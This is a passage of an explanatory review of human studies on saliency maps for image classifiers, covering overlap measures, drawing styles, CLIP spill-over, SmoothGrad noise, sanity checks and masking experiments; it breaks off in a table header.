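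Some papers rely on saliency coverage alone. *SL-CBM* (2026) introduces a "Compact IoU" to keep large maps from getting inflated scores. Compact IoU divides the shared area by the map's own area, so it is the same as saliency coverage. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) uses the same ratio and counts a map as a hit if more than half of it lies within the object. By this standard, a single marked pixel on the dog's nose would be perfect, and the second mask of the dog is far better than the first, though people tend to prefer the opposite.

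### Masks, contours and heatmaps of the same maps

Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment on how drawing style affects judgements of object match. They split 90 participants into three equal groups, and each group saw Grad-CAM maps drawn in only one style: masks, contour lines or heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a large photograph with the object's outline drawn on it, next to a three-by-three grid with nine versions of the same overlay. They ticked every version they judged to capture the object, and could leave all nine unticked.

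The nine versions differed only in their settings. Masks varied in their threshold. Contour drawings had five lines, coloured from dark red to bright yellow as the score rose, and varied in the score at which the lowest line appeared. Heatmaps varied in the lower and upper limits of the colour scale. The researchers spread the nine settings evenly over the possible range, so the number of versions a participant ticked measures how much of that range they accepted.

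The study used maps chosen to be hard to judge. A third of the trials used over-covering maps, with an object coverage of at least 0.75 and a saliency coverage of at most 0.25. Another third used under-covering maps, with these limits swapped, and the rest used partly matching maps, with both coverages between 0.35 and 0.65. By the equation above, the IoU could not exceed 0.25 for over-covering or under-covering maps, or 0.48 for partly matching ones. Participants therefore saw no close match in the main part of the study, although they had to pass a test with four easy cases before starting.

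Many of the maps explained a label other than that of the outlined object. For each photograph, the researchers computed maps for the five labels the network scored highest, then removed near-duplicates. If a photograph showed a dog with a tennis ball and the dog was outlined, a map for "tennis ball" that highlighted the ball would match the outlined object poorly. A participant would be right to reject it, although it may be a good explanation of "tennis ball". This isn't a problem for a study of perception, but it means that the number of ticks doesn't measure how well Grad-CAM explains a classifier.

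### Viewers make use of the shades

Participants accepted more versions as IoU rose, and the increase was steeper for contours and heatmaps than for masks. For each 0.1 rise in IoU, they accepted about 0.85 more contours, 0.80 more heatmaps and 0.44 more masks, with a margin of about 0.17 on each. Over the study's full range of IoU, this adds up to between three and four more acceptances for contours and heatmaps, and about two more for masks.

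Drawing style had no significant effect on its own. This is consistent with the difference in slopes, because people reject a map that mostly misses the object however it is drawn. Their verdicts differed by style only as the match improved.

Zhao and colleagues think that people use a heatmap's shades to discount weakly highlighted regions, which a mask shows the same way as strong ones. In their example, the map of a polar bear has two bright areas, on the upper and lower body, with a darker waist between them. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps of this map, while another accepted only three of the masks. The masks disconnected the bear's upper and lower body, which the second participant apparently found harder to tolerate.

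The number of ticks also depends on how much the picture changes from one setting to the next, which may explain part of the difference. Raising a mask's threshold removes whole areas, while raising the lowest contour line leaves the bright inner lines and their colours in place. The nine contour drawings may therefore look more alike than the nine masks, and someone who accepts one contour drawing is likely to accept its neighbours too. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing one version of each map, at whatever setting suits its style best, although answers to single versions varied widely in the early trials.

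The difference between masks and the other two styles fits fairly well with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which found no significant difference between heatmaps and blur displays. Blur displays keep intermediate scores, as heatmaps do. Contours also show several levels, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between contours and heatmaps. Only masks discard the intermediate scores, and Yang and colleagues didn't test masks. But guessing a label is a different task from judging object match, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

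Colours may matter more for some viewers than for others. *See What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes between perceiving, comprehending and interpreting an explanation, and reports that the choice of colours significantly affected how visually impaired people dealt with heatmaps. Zhao and colleagues used a single colour scale, from dark red to bright yellow, so their study can't show whether the choice of colours matters.

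### A halo is easier to forgive than a gap

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions of an over-covering map and 2.41 of an under-covering one, whereas measures based on saliency coverage rank under-covering maps higher. Participants accepted more versions of over-covering maps drawn as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90) than of those drawn as masks (2.63). Mohseni and colleagues had found a similar leniency towards background in ratings of cat and dog maps, using different participants and a different question, so the leniency is unlikely to come only from the grid of nine.

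Some of the nine versions had less of the halo around the object, so the averages do not show that people liked the halo. Zhao and colleagues also analysed which settings participants accepted. Participants accepted under-covering maps most often at low thresholds, where the mask is largest, and over-covering maps most often at higher thresholds, where the mask has shrunk towards the object. Partly matching maps fell in between. People seem to have looked for the version whose setting made up for the map's error.

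Most studies show every map at one fixed setting, which is a problem because the setting can affect which method raters prefer. Suppose method A produces broad maps, method B produces narrow ones, and a researcher draws both as masks with a threshold of 0.3. Raters will probably prefer B, whose maps need a low threshold, but at 0.7 they may prefer A. Neither result would be much evidence about which method is better.

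Participants' verdicts on contours depended less on the setting, and they still accepted contours at values where they rejected masks. For heatmaps, the lower limit of the colour scale mattered most. Colouring the full range from 0 to 1, as is usual, led to much the same answers as narrower ranges with the same midpoint. This is reassuring for studies that use ordinary heatmaps, at least those showing Grad-CAM maps.

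The second analysis also confirmed that participants were more likely to accept a version that matched better. An increase of 0.1 in IoU multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.5 for masks and 1.8 for contours. But answers still varied a lot between maps with nearly the same IoU, so Zhao and colleagues doubt that automatic scores can replace human judgement.

They used their results to build a tool with a slider for the drawing setting and a bar chart of predicted approval. In one example, the map highlights both a microphone and the hand holding it, and the tool predicts that people will reject it at every setting. In another, it predicts approval over a wide range of settings. The tool is meant to help designers anticipate how people will react, but someone could also use it to find the setting that makes their own method look best. Raters would then approve of the map even though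 its underlying scores had not changed.

### Scattered scores, jagged outlines and tired viewers

Zhao and colleagues also measured each map's entropy, which is high when its scores spread over many levels and low when most pixels score close to one of a few values. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels with a score in band $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A map with half its pixels in the lowest band and half in the highest has an entropy of 1. If the pixels are spread evenly over eight bands, the entropy is 3.

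People tended to accept fewer versions of high-entropy maps. In the first analysis, the overall slope was too uncertain to support a conclusion (−0.48 ± 0.80), but the effect differed between kinds of mismatch and was strongest for over-covering maps. An over-covering map of a rose hip with a complicated pattern of high scores got only two ticks as a heatmap, while a simpler map that covered a bird got six. In the second analysis, higher entropy clearly lowered acceptance of both masks and contours. The researchers had expected the effect to depend on the drawing style, but found no sign of this.

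They attribute the effect to how much the nine versions differ. If a map has only a few distinct levels, its versions look much the same, and a viewer accepts or rejects most of them together. A map with many levels looks different at each setting, so fewer versions can be right. Contours may have gained more ticks than masks for the same reason, which suggests that the entropy result also depends partly on the grid of nine versions. The result is also weak evidence about visual noise, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not where they are. A smooth transition from red to blue can have the same entropy as scattered speckles.

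Participants accepted more versions for objects with complicated shapes, whatever the drawing style or kind of mismatch. Zhao and colleagues had expected such shapes to make judgements harder. They measured shape by dividing the length of an imaginary rubber band stretched around the object by the length of the object's outline. The result is 1 for a ball, about 0.8 for a plus sign made of five equal squares, and lower still for an animal with thin, spread legs. They don't explain why participants accepted more versions for complicated shapes. Perhaps people don't expect a soft blob to follow every leg of a spider and judge it by the body alone, but nobody has tested this.

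Participants also reported more mental effort with contours than with heatmaps. After the trials, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt, and mental effort averaged 5.6 with contours and 5.0 with heatmaps. That is a small difference between two groups of 30 people, but contours also brought no significant gain in acceptance, so there is little reason to prefer them for this task.

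All the maps came from Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, which gives them a coarse grid and soft edges, so the findings may not hold for methods that produce finer or speckled maps. The study had no right answers, so a higher number of ticks shows that people were more accepting, but not whether they were more accurate. Drawing style probably matters less in a typical collection than it did with these difficult maps. Zhao and colleagues expected it to matter little when a map clearly hits or misses the object.

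The study also covered only one of the two sources of boundary ambiguity. Participants saw the object's outline on the large photograph, so they always knew which object was meant and only had to decide how far the highlighting extended. People given a heatmap without an outline also have to work out which object it belongs to.

### Which object is the map about?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) gives an early indication that saliency maps can be difficult for non-specialists to judge. It used networks trained on pictures that included a written caption, and tests suggested that the networks relied much more on the image than on the caption. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at saliency maps of these pictures and judged whether the image or the caption had mattered more. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But whenever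 one of the two kinds of map conveyed the right answer, the other conveyed the wrong one. The method therefore had a strong effect that doesn't show in the average, and workers may have read each map quite consistently.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent form of the problem in *Disentangling Hallucinations*. With a model such as CLIP, a saliency map for "sheep" should show which parts of a picture fit that word. But when a photograph shows only a horse and a dog, the map often highlights one of them.

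They trace this to the way these models represent phrases. CLIP turns each phrase into a long list of numbers, an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow of length one. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two arrows measures how similar the phrases are to the model. Any arrow $a_B$ is the sum of a part that points along another arrow $a_A$ and a part $a_{B\perp A}$ at right angles to it. If the saliency map $V$ depends on the embedding in a linear way, it splits up in the same manner:

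$$a_B = \cos(\theta)\,a_A + a_{B\perp A} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_B = \cos(\theta)\,V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

The map for "sheep" therefore contains a weaker copy of the map for "dog". The 1,000 ImageNet category names have an average pairwise similarity of 0.59, and no pair has a similarity of zero.

Suppose "dog" is the arrow (1, 0) and "sheep" is (0.6, 0.8). A patch of the photograph that fits "dog" perfectly scores 1 for "dog" but still 0.6 for "sheep". If no other patch scores higher for "sheep", rescaling turns 0.6 into the brightest red on the map, and the viewer sees a highlighted dog. Bilgiç and colleagues propose orthogonal semantic projection, which removes from "sheep" the part it shares with "dog" before computing the map. This leaves (0, 0.8), which is stretched back to length 1, giving (0, 1). The dog patch now scores 0 for "sheep", while a patch that fits "sheep" perfectly scores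 0.8.

The equation is only approximate for several of the methods, since some of them set negative values to zero. The second part of the map can also cancel or strengthen the copy of the dog. In tests of five methods, maps tended to highlight absent objects more when the phrases were more similar, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.35, so similarity accounts for about 3% to 12% of the variation in that highlighting.

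To test whether the remedy helps viewers, Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people from 21 countries, with no required background. They took 50 photographs that each contained at least two different objects, and made heatmaps for two of those objects and one absent object. They used five methods, each with and without the projection, which produced 1,500 heatmaps. Each participant saw 30 of them, plus an easy one as an attention check, which 98% passed. Participants weren't told the phrase behind the heatmap, and had to choose which of the two objects the model was focusing on, or "none of them". They then rated their confidence, learned the correct answer, and rated how well the heatmap helped them understand it.

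The projection made people more accurate and more confident, and they rated the heatmaps higher. These improvements held across levels of education and AI expertise. The choice of method affected accuracy even more than the projection did. Going by the published test statistics, the method accounts for about 15% of the variation in accuracy and the projection for about 7%, each calculated with the other's effect set aside. For confidence, the figures are about 4% and 2%. So spill-over from one object to another misleads people, and changing the map can reduce the errors without changing the drawing style.

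The user study tested the projection under easier conditions than it would face in ordinary use. The researchers gave it a list of just three objects, the two in the photograph and the absent one, which were exactly the objects participants might confuse. In other experiments they used longer lists, generated by a language model or taken from ImageNet. These also improved how well the maps separated present from absent objects, but participants did not see those maps.

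The researchers treated the phrase they had entered as the correct answer and judged a map by whether viewers could recover that phrase from it. But if the dog raises CLIP's score for "sheep", a map for "sheep" that highlights the dog is faithful, and removing the highlight hides something true about the model. Bilgiç and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding and removing pixels in order of saliency and recording CLIP's score for the original phrase. The projection improved the results for Grad-CAM and two other methods and left them practically unchanged for a fourth. This is some evidence that the cleaner maps are no less faithful, but the test seems to have used objects that were in the picture, while the concern is about maps for absent objects.

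### A bird's belly and a bird's outline

The coverage measures compare a map with the outline of the whole object, but a classifier rarely needs the whole object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) criticises the use of saliency maps as rough outlines to train programs that separate objects from their background. The same argument also applies to evaluation. A saliency map marks what decided the label, which may be the wings of an aeroplane or the belly of a bird. A map that highlights only the belly can be faithful to the classifier and still fail as an outline.

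If the belly makes up a fifth of the bird, a map that marks it exactly has a saliency coverage of 1, an object coverage of 0.2 and an IoU of 0.2. That is about the same IoU as the mask that covered the dog and a large patch of grass. Human judges may be no more helpful than IoU here. The belly map is under-covering by the definitions of Zhao and colleagues, and their participants accepted fewer versions of under-covering maps than of over-covering ones on average. One of the three criteria they were given was to look for the most characteristic parts of the object, but another was whether the highlighting covered most of it.

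Somani and Prasad compared nine explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with several collections of images. On the Pascal VOC photographs, which show everyday objects, the average IoU with the object's outline was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, hides patches of the image. Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the object on average when the outlines came from SAM2, a program that finds an object's edges from a few marked points. IoU cannot exceed object coverage, so the two Grad-CAM results must come from different masks, different outlines or both, and a reader's impression of the method would depend on which result is quoted.

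The methods also disagreed with each other, and the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME maps for the same photographs and classifier was often below 0.4. When the overlap is that low, at most one of the two maps can match the outline closely. The other may still be right about the classifier, because a picture may contain more than one sufficient reason for a label. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) shows a case in which a classifier gives the correct label from the region inside a mask alone, and also from the region outside it alone. A test that removes the marked region would give this mask a poor score, since the classifier can still use the rest. So it can be hard to find a single correct region even without relying on human judgement or outlines.

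Some standards are worse than a careful outline. Boggust and colleagues used bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around objects, for their ImageNet examples because exact outlines weren't available. A thin object lying diagonally across its box may fill less than half of it, and a map that highlights the background in the corners would still have perfect saliency coverage. Zhao and colleagues chose a dataset with exact outlines partly for this reason. The combined drawings that Mohseni and colleagues used are better in another respect, because the team could compare them with the saliency maps pixel by pixel, without a threshold.

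Boggust and colleagues use the outline more modestly. They sort images by coverage to find those in which a model may be relying on something unexpected, then inspect them. Among correctly labelled images with low scores, they found an electric locomotive for which the map highlighted the tracks. Among the errors was a picture the model had labelled "arctic fox", apparently because of the snow. A poor match is then a reason to examine the classifier and need not be a fault in the map. The approach still assumes that the maps are faithful, which Boggust and colleagues regard as a separate question.

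## Does visual noise make people judge worse, or only like the map less?

People give noisy saliency maps lower ratings, but few experiments have measured whether the noise makes them worse at a task. The study of drawing styles by Zhao and colleagues can't show this because it used only smooth Grad-CAM maps, and speckle occurs mainly in maps made from derivatives. How removing speckle affects viewers depends partly on whether the speckle carries information about the classifier.

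### Why gradient maps look speckled

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate between nearly identical images. They added a faint random pattern to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivative of the class score with respect to a single pixel. The first and last images would look identical to a person, and the network classified all of the images correctly, but the derivative changed a great deal. Most units in such networks output zero for any negative input, so the derivative can jump, and nothing in ordinary training makes it vary smoothly.

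Suppose a class score depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel as $S(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. The graph looks like a straight line with slope 1, because the sine term never changes the score by more than 0.001. But the derivative is $1 + \cos(1000x)$, which can take any value from 0 to 2. Two neighbouring pixels with the same real influence could therefore appear black and bright white on the saliency map, because their brightness values fall at different points on the sine wave.

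SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for class $c$ from every copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. In the ripple example, if the noise is much wider than the ripple, the average of 50 derivatives will usually lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, partly for whether the highlights stayed on the object, so the method's tuning already favours object match.

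*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains what the smoothed map describes. If the derivatives keep their signs, their average over all possible noise is exactly the gradient of a different function, the classifier's score averaged over noisy copies of the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x+g)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(x+g)\big]$$

SmoothGrad approximates the map of a blurred version of the classifier. Stronger noise makes the map smoother, but the map then describes the classifier's behaviour over a wider range of images, not just the one the viewer sees. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own, because the random changes can push pixels outside the valid range, for example to darker than black. The paper puts the proportion of this noise at up to 12.6%.

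### Does the noise belong to the method or the classifier?

Eight years after SmoothGrad, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the speckle reflects features the network has learned or a limitation of the method. SmoothGrad's results give some support to the second explanation. If the scattered pixels mattered across a range of similar images, they would remain when the maps for those images were averaged. They disappear, which suggests that they mattered only for tiny changes to one exact image.

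But that sensitivity can be real and important. Attackers exploit these small-scale slopes to change a network's answer without visibly changing the picture, so a smoothed map may hide part of what someone worried about attacks needs to know.

Bhusal and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to look at the classifier. For a very simple network whose score is $H(w \cdot x)$, with weights $w$ and a smooth function $H$, they show how far the gradient map $\phi$ can change between two similar images $x$ and $x'$:

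$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\; \|w\|^2\; \|x' - x\|$$

The first factor is the sharpest bend in $H$, and the second is the squared size of the weights. Both are properties of the classifier, so a network with gentler bends in $H$ and smaller weights has steadier gradient maps. The proof covers only one layer, but the same gradient method gave more concentrated maps for networks trained on altered images, which would be hard to explain if the noise came from the method alone.

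It seems most likely that the classifier's slope really is erratic and that the gradient map shows it correctly. If so, it is unclear how much this erratic behaviour matters to the decision a viewer wants explained.

### Cleaner maps from different classifiers

Bhusal and colleagues also ran a substantial recent study of how people react to noisy and cleaner gradient maps. They included three kinds of network: those trained on ordinary images, those trained on altered images, and those trained on altered images with an extra smoothing step inside the network. This step blurs a copy of each feature map from an early block of layers with a small filter, mixes the blurred copies and adds them to the originals.

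The participants were 65 master's and doctoral students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They saw 20 test pictures from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and each picture came with a gradient map from every network. They didn't know which network a map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether they trusted the classification based on it. At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand.

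| | Ordinary training | Altered images | Altered images and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Faithfulness score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
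| Faithfulness score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The students liked the speckled maps least, and many called them too noisy. But the amount of speckle doesn't fully explain their preferences. On CIFAR-10, adding the smoothing step lowered the maps' Gini index, a measure of how concentrated they are, by only 0.01, yet twice as many students chose the smoothed version. They complained that the unsmoothed maps left out structure around the object and praised the smoothed ones for matching it better, so their choice seems to have depended more on object match than on visual noise.

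Smoothing raised the sufficiency rating by 0.34 points but the trust rating by only 0.06. Even the highest trust rating was barely above the middle of the scale, so the students found the cleaner maps more informative but still did not trust the classifier much.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of noise, because every map came from a different classifier. The preferred network was wrong on 19.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, about twice as often as the standard network, but it was far more resistant to attacks. Whether the students were right to trust it more depends on where it would be used. They didn't have to predict the network's answers or find its mistakes, so the study contains no evidence that cleaner maps helped them do either.

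Measured faithfulness changed much less than one might expect from the ratings. To measure it, Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps using neighbouring pixels and a little noise, and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. The score rose by 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST from ordinary training to the preferred version, while the sufficiency rating rose by 1.25 of a possible 4 points.

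These scales have no common unit, and 0.04 is a fifth of the original CIFAR-10 score, so it doesn't follow that people overreacted. A network's output may also fall faster for reasons unrelated to its map. But on Fashion-MNIST, training on altered images without smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness score, even though the ratings for both datasets combined rose by about a point.

Another measure got worse while the ratings improved. It compares how much a map changes between similar images with how much the classifier's outputs change, and lower values are better. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 with ordinary training to 2.54 with the preferred version. The students could hardly have noticed this, since they saw only one map for each picture and network.

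None of the raters was a non-specialist. Students of computer vision may have learned to see a clean map as a sign of a good method, in which case other people would mind speckle less. Or people who have never seen a gradient map may find speckle more off-putting than the students do. This study doesn't show that non-specialists dislike noise too, although it is reasonable to expect that they do.

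Two other studies give indirect support. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 participants ranked four maps of each picture from most to least helpful. They preferred the maps from the paper's own method, and later said this was because those maps looked clear and crisp. This again measures liking, since no task tested whether the preferred maps helped. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) covers a different kind of explanation, which describes in words what a single unit in a network responds to. Some participants reported that noise and low resolution in the images and masks made the explanations hard to evaluate. This suggests that noise makes evaluation take more effort, but participants also mentioned unclear cases and wanted better instructions, so it is unknown how much of the difficulty came from noise.

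### A clean map of a network with random weights

A map can look clean and still depend very little on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time starting from the output, and computing a new map after each step. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

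Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps, which look like outline drawings, stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. When the method multiplied the gradient by the image, a bird in the photograph remained recognisable after many blocks had been randomised. The signs of the scores stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but this change isn't visible in an overlay that ignores signs.

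In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. For handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

To see why outlines appear without any learning, Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$. The network slides the filter over the image and adds up all positive results. Let $a$ be 1 wherever the filter gives a positive result and 0 elsewhere. The derivative for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is then

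$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

In a patch of clear sky, $a$ has the same value everywhere, so all the derivatives are equal. At the edge of a bird's wing, the pattern of zeros and ones changes, and so do the derivatives. The outline of the wing can therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they didn't prove it.

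Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. A person who sees a neatly outlined beak may take it as the reason for the label "bird". The researchers warn of this risk, but they compared the maps by eye and with similarity measures and did not test how viewers judge them. If raters mainly object to speckle, they should rate these outline-like maps highly, whatever the state of the network.

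### What critics of the checks found

Researchers still use the weight-randomisation check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but several replies have questioned what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A correct map of the trained network should highlight it, and a map of an untrained network may do so too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method responds to the classifier.

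They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. One used pairs of small pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso, while for an untrained network it highlighted both pictures. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. The evidence is mostly example maps from a few artificial tasks, but it shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the classifier.

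Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem that bears directly on noise. The checks often measure how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are using a formula that includes this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two identical maps, the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that only produced new random noise each time would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the classifier's weights. Noisy maps tend to get lower scores from raters and better results on this test, but neither tendency has much to do with faithfulness.

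Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged. They still respond to a fish's outline but not to a smooth lake, so a faithful map may continue to highlight the outline. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should change only a little. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights may themselves make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

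Binder and colleagues also covered image regions with blurred patches in order of saliency, and guided backpropagation was more faithful than the plain gradient on this test. They recommend using weight randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods whose maps do. They question what the check reveals about a method, but they don't dispute that a map can still show a tidy picture of a bird when much of the network has random weights.

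### Tasks with one fixed classifier

Testing whether noise makes people judge worse requires adding noise to one classifier's maps and scoring non-specialists on a task with correct answers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Two older studies come closest.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 Mechanical Turk workers partly hidden photographs of faces. Workers judged whether each person was angry or happy, or answered "I don't know". Saliency maps of one fixed classifier determined which pixels were visible, starting with the highest-scoring 5% and rising in ten steps to 60%. Every method revealed the same number of pixels at each step, but gradient maps revealed more scattered pixels, so the comparison comes fairly close to varying only the noise.

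Workers did worst with the plain gradient and best with guided backpropagation, and the gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The gradient also led to the most "I don't know" answers. Once more than 45% of the pixels were visible, workers recognised the expression reliably with every method. Response times rose slightly at around 15% visibility, which Biessmann and Refiano interpret as greater mental effort, but this shows the effect of seeing few pixels, not of noise as such.

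Accuracy fell to about 20% when the fewest pixels were shown, although guessing between two emotions would give 50%. "I don't know" must have counted as a wrong answer, so some of the gap between methods reflects how willing people were to answer. Each worker also saw the same ten faces with all three methods, so someone who had already seen a face mostly uncovered could recognise it later from fewer pixels. The random order of trials spread this advantage across the methods but probably made the differences between them look smaller.

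The experiment shows that scattered pixels make a face harder to read. The workers were judging the person's expression rather than the classifier, so it doesn't show that the pixels make a classifier harder to understand. The classifier also labelled only about 59% of the photographs correctly, when calling every face happy would have been right for 61%. A map that helped people recognise a smile is therefore very unlikely to have done so by showing what this classifier had learned about smiles.

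In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Several groups saw the same neural network's estimates, but with different maps. One group got the network's own maps, which mostly marked eyes, lines on the face and the area around the mouth. Another got maps from a network that had learned to use the background, and a third got random blobs near the edge of the picture. The blobs were smooth, so the study varied whether the highlights made sense but not how noisy they looked.

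| | Mean error in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate, no map | 10.0 | – |
| Estimate only | 8.4 | – |
| Estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and a map from the background network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random blobs | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Error did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, and the poor maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the estimate. The study was large enough to detect a difference of one year with high probability, but not to rule out one of half a year. People who had the network's estimate could also do reasonably well without looking at the map. One worker who saw the random blobs remarked that the network was bad at finding the face, but followed its estimates because they sounded mostly right.

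## Do finer masks help people read an explanation?

When researchers keep the visible area equal, neither fine nor coarse masks are better in general. In the experiment with happy and angry faces, workers did worse when the visible pixels were more scattered, although every method revealed the same number. This suggests that coarse masks may be easier to read, but they can also reveal the wrong part of an object, while a fine mask can follow the object's outline.

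### What 5% of a photograph can show

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels. Grad-CAM, with its 7-by-7 grid, usually shows this area as one or two rounded blobs, together covering about two and a half grid cells. A gradient map can pick out any 2,500 pixels, while a method that scores superpixels, such as LIME, reveals a few whole patches.

People see an edge where neighbouring pixels differ, so they need to see neighbours. A block of 50 by 50 pixels contains 4,900 pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. If the same 2,500 pixels lay scattered at random, the expected number of visible pairs would be the number of pairs in the whole photograph times the square of the visible share:

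$$2 \times 224 \times 223 \times \left(\frac{2500}{50176}\right)^2 \approx 248$$

The scattered pixels show colours from across the scene, which may be enough to tell a desert from an office. The block shows fine detail, but only in one place. Real gradient maps fall between the two because their high scores tend to cluster.

Superpixels also reveal shape through their borders. If a patch ends exactly where a lighthouse meets the sky, a viewer could recognise the tower even with the patch filled in plain grey. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, mention a similar problem with an online game in which one player uncovers a picture for another. The second player can sometimes recognise the object from the shape of the uncovered area. As with LIME's cut-outs, the viewer learns nothing about the classifier from a superpixel's outline.

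### Lighthouses, dining rooms and deserts

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of mask at TU Dresden, using 60 photographs from the Places365 dataset. Twenty showed a lighthouse or windmill, 20 an office or dining room, and 20 a desert or wheat field. Each mask left exactly 5% of the photograph visible and blacked out the rest.

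Two kinds of mask came from 25 people in an earlier study. One used eye-tracking records of where they looked while classifying the photographs, and the other used polygons they drew around the area they considered most relevant. The team combined the records and kept the 5% with the most weight.

The other two kinds explained a ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, which the team had trained on Places365. One was Grad-CAM. The other was XRAI, which starts from a pixel-level method called Integrated Gradients. That method blends a black or white picture $x'$ gradually into the photograph $x$ and adds up the derivatives of the class score $S$ along the way:

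$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Müller and colleagues consider the pixel scores from Integrated Gradients too sparse and fragmented for people to read. XRAI divides the photograph into patches and uses these scores to weight each patch. Participants saw only the XRAI masks, so the experiments don't show how well people would read the pixel scores themselves.

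Each of the first two experiments had 24 participants from the university's volunteer pool, with average ages of 28 and 25. Müller and colleagues report the participants' age, gender and native language, but not whether they knew about machine learning. Participants read a word such as "desert" for one second, then saw a mask and pressed a key to say whether it matched. Half of the words were wrong, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

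In the first experiment, a wrong word could name any of the other five categories. This made the task easy, because someone who couldn't identify a dark square as a computer monitor could still tell that it wasn't part of a desert. In the second experiment, the wrong word always named the most similar category, such as "dining room" for an office. Afterwards, 32 of the 48 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each mask depicted its category.

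| | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
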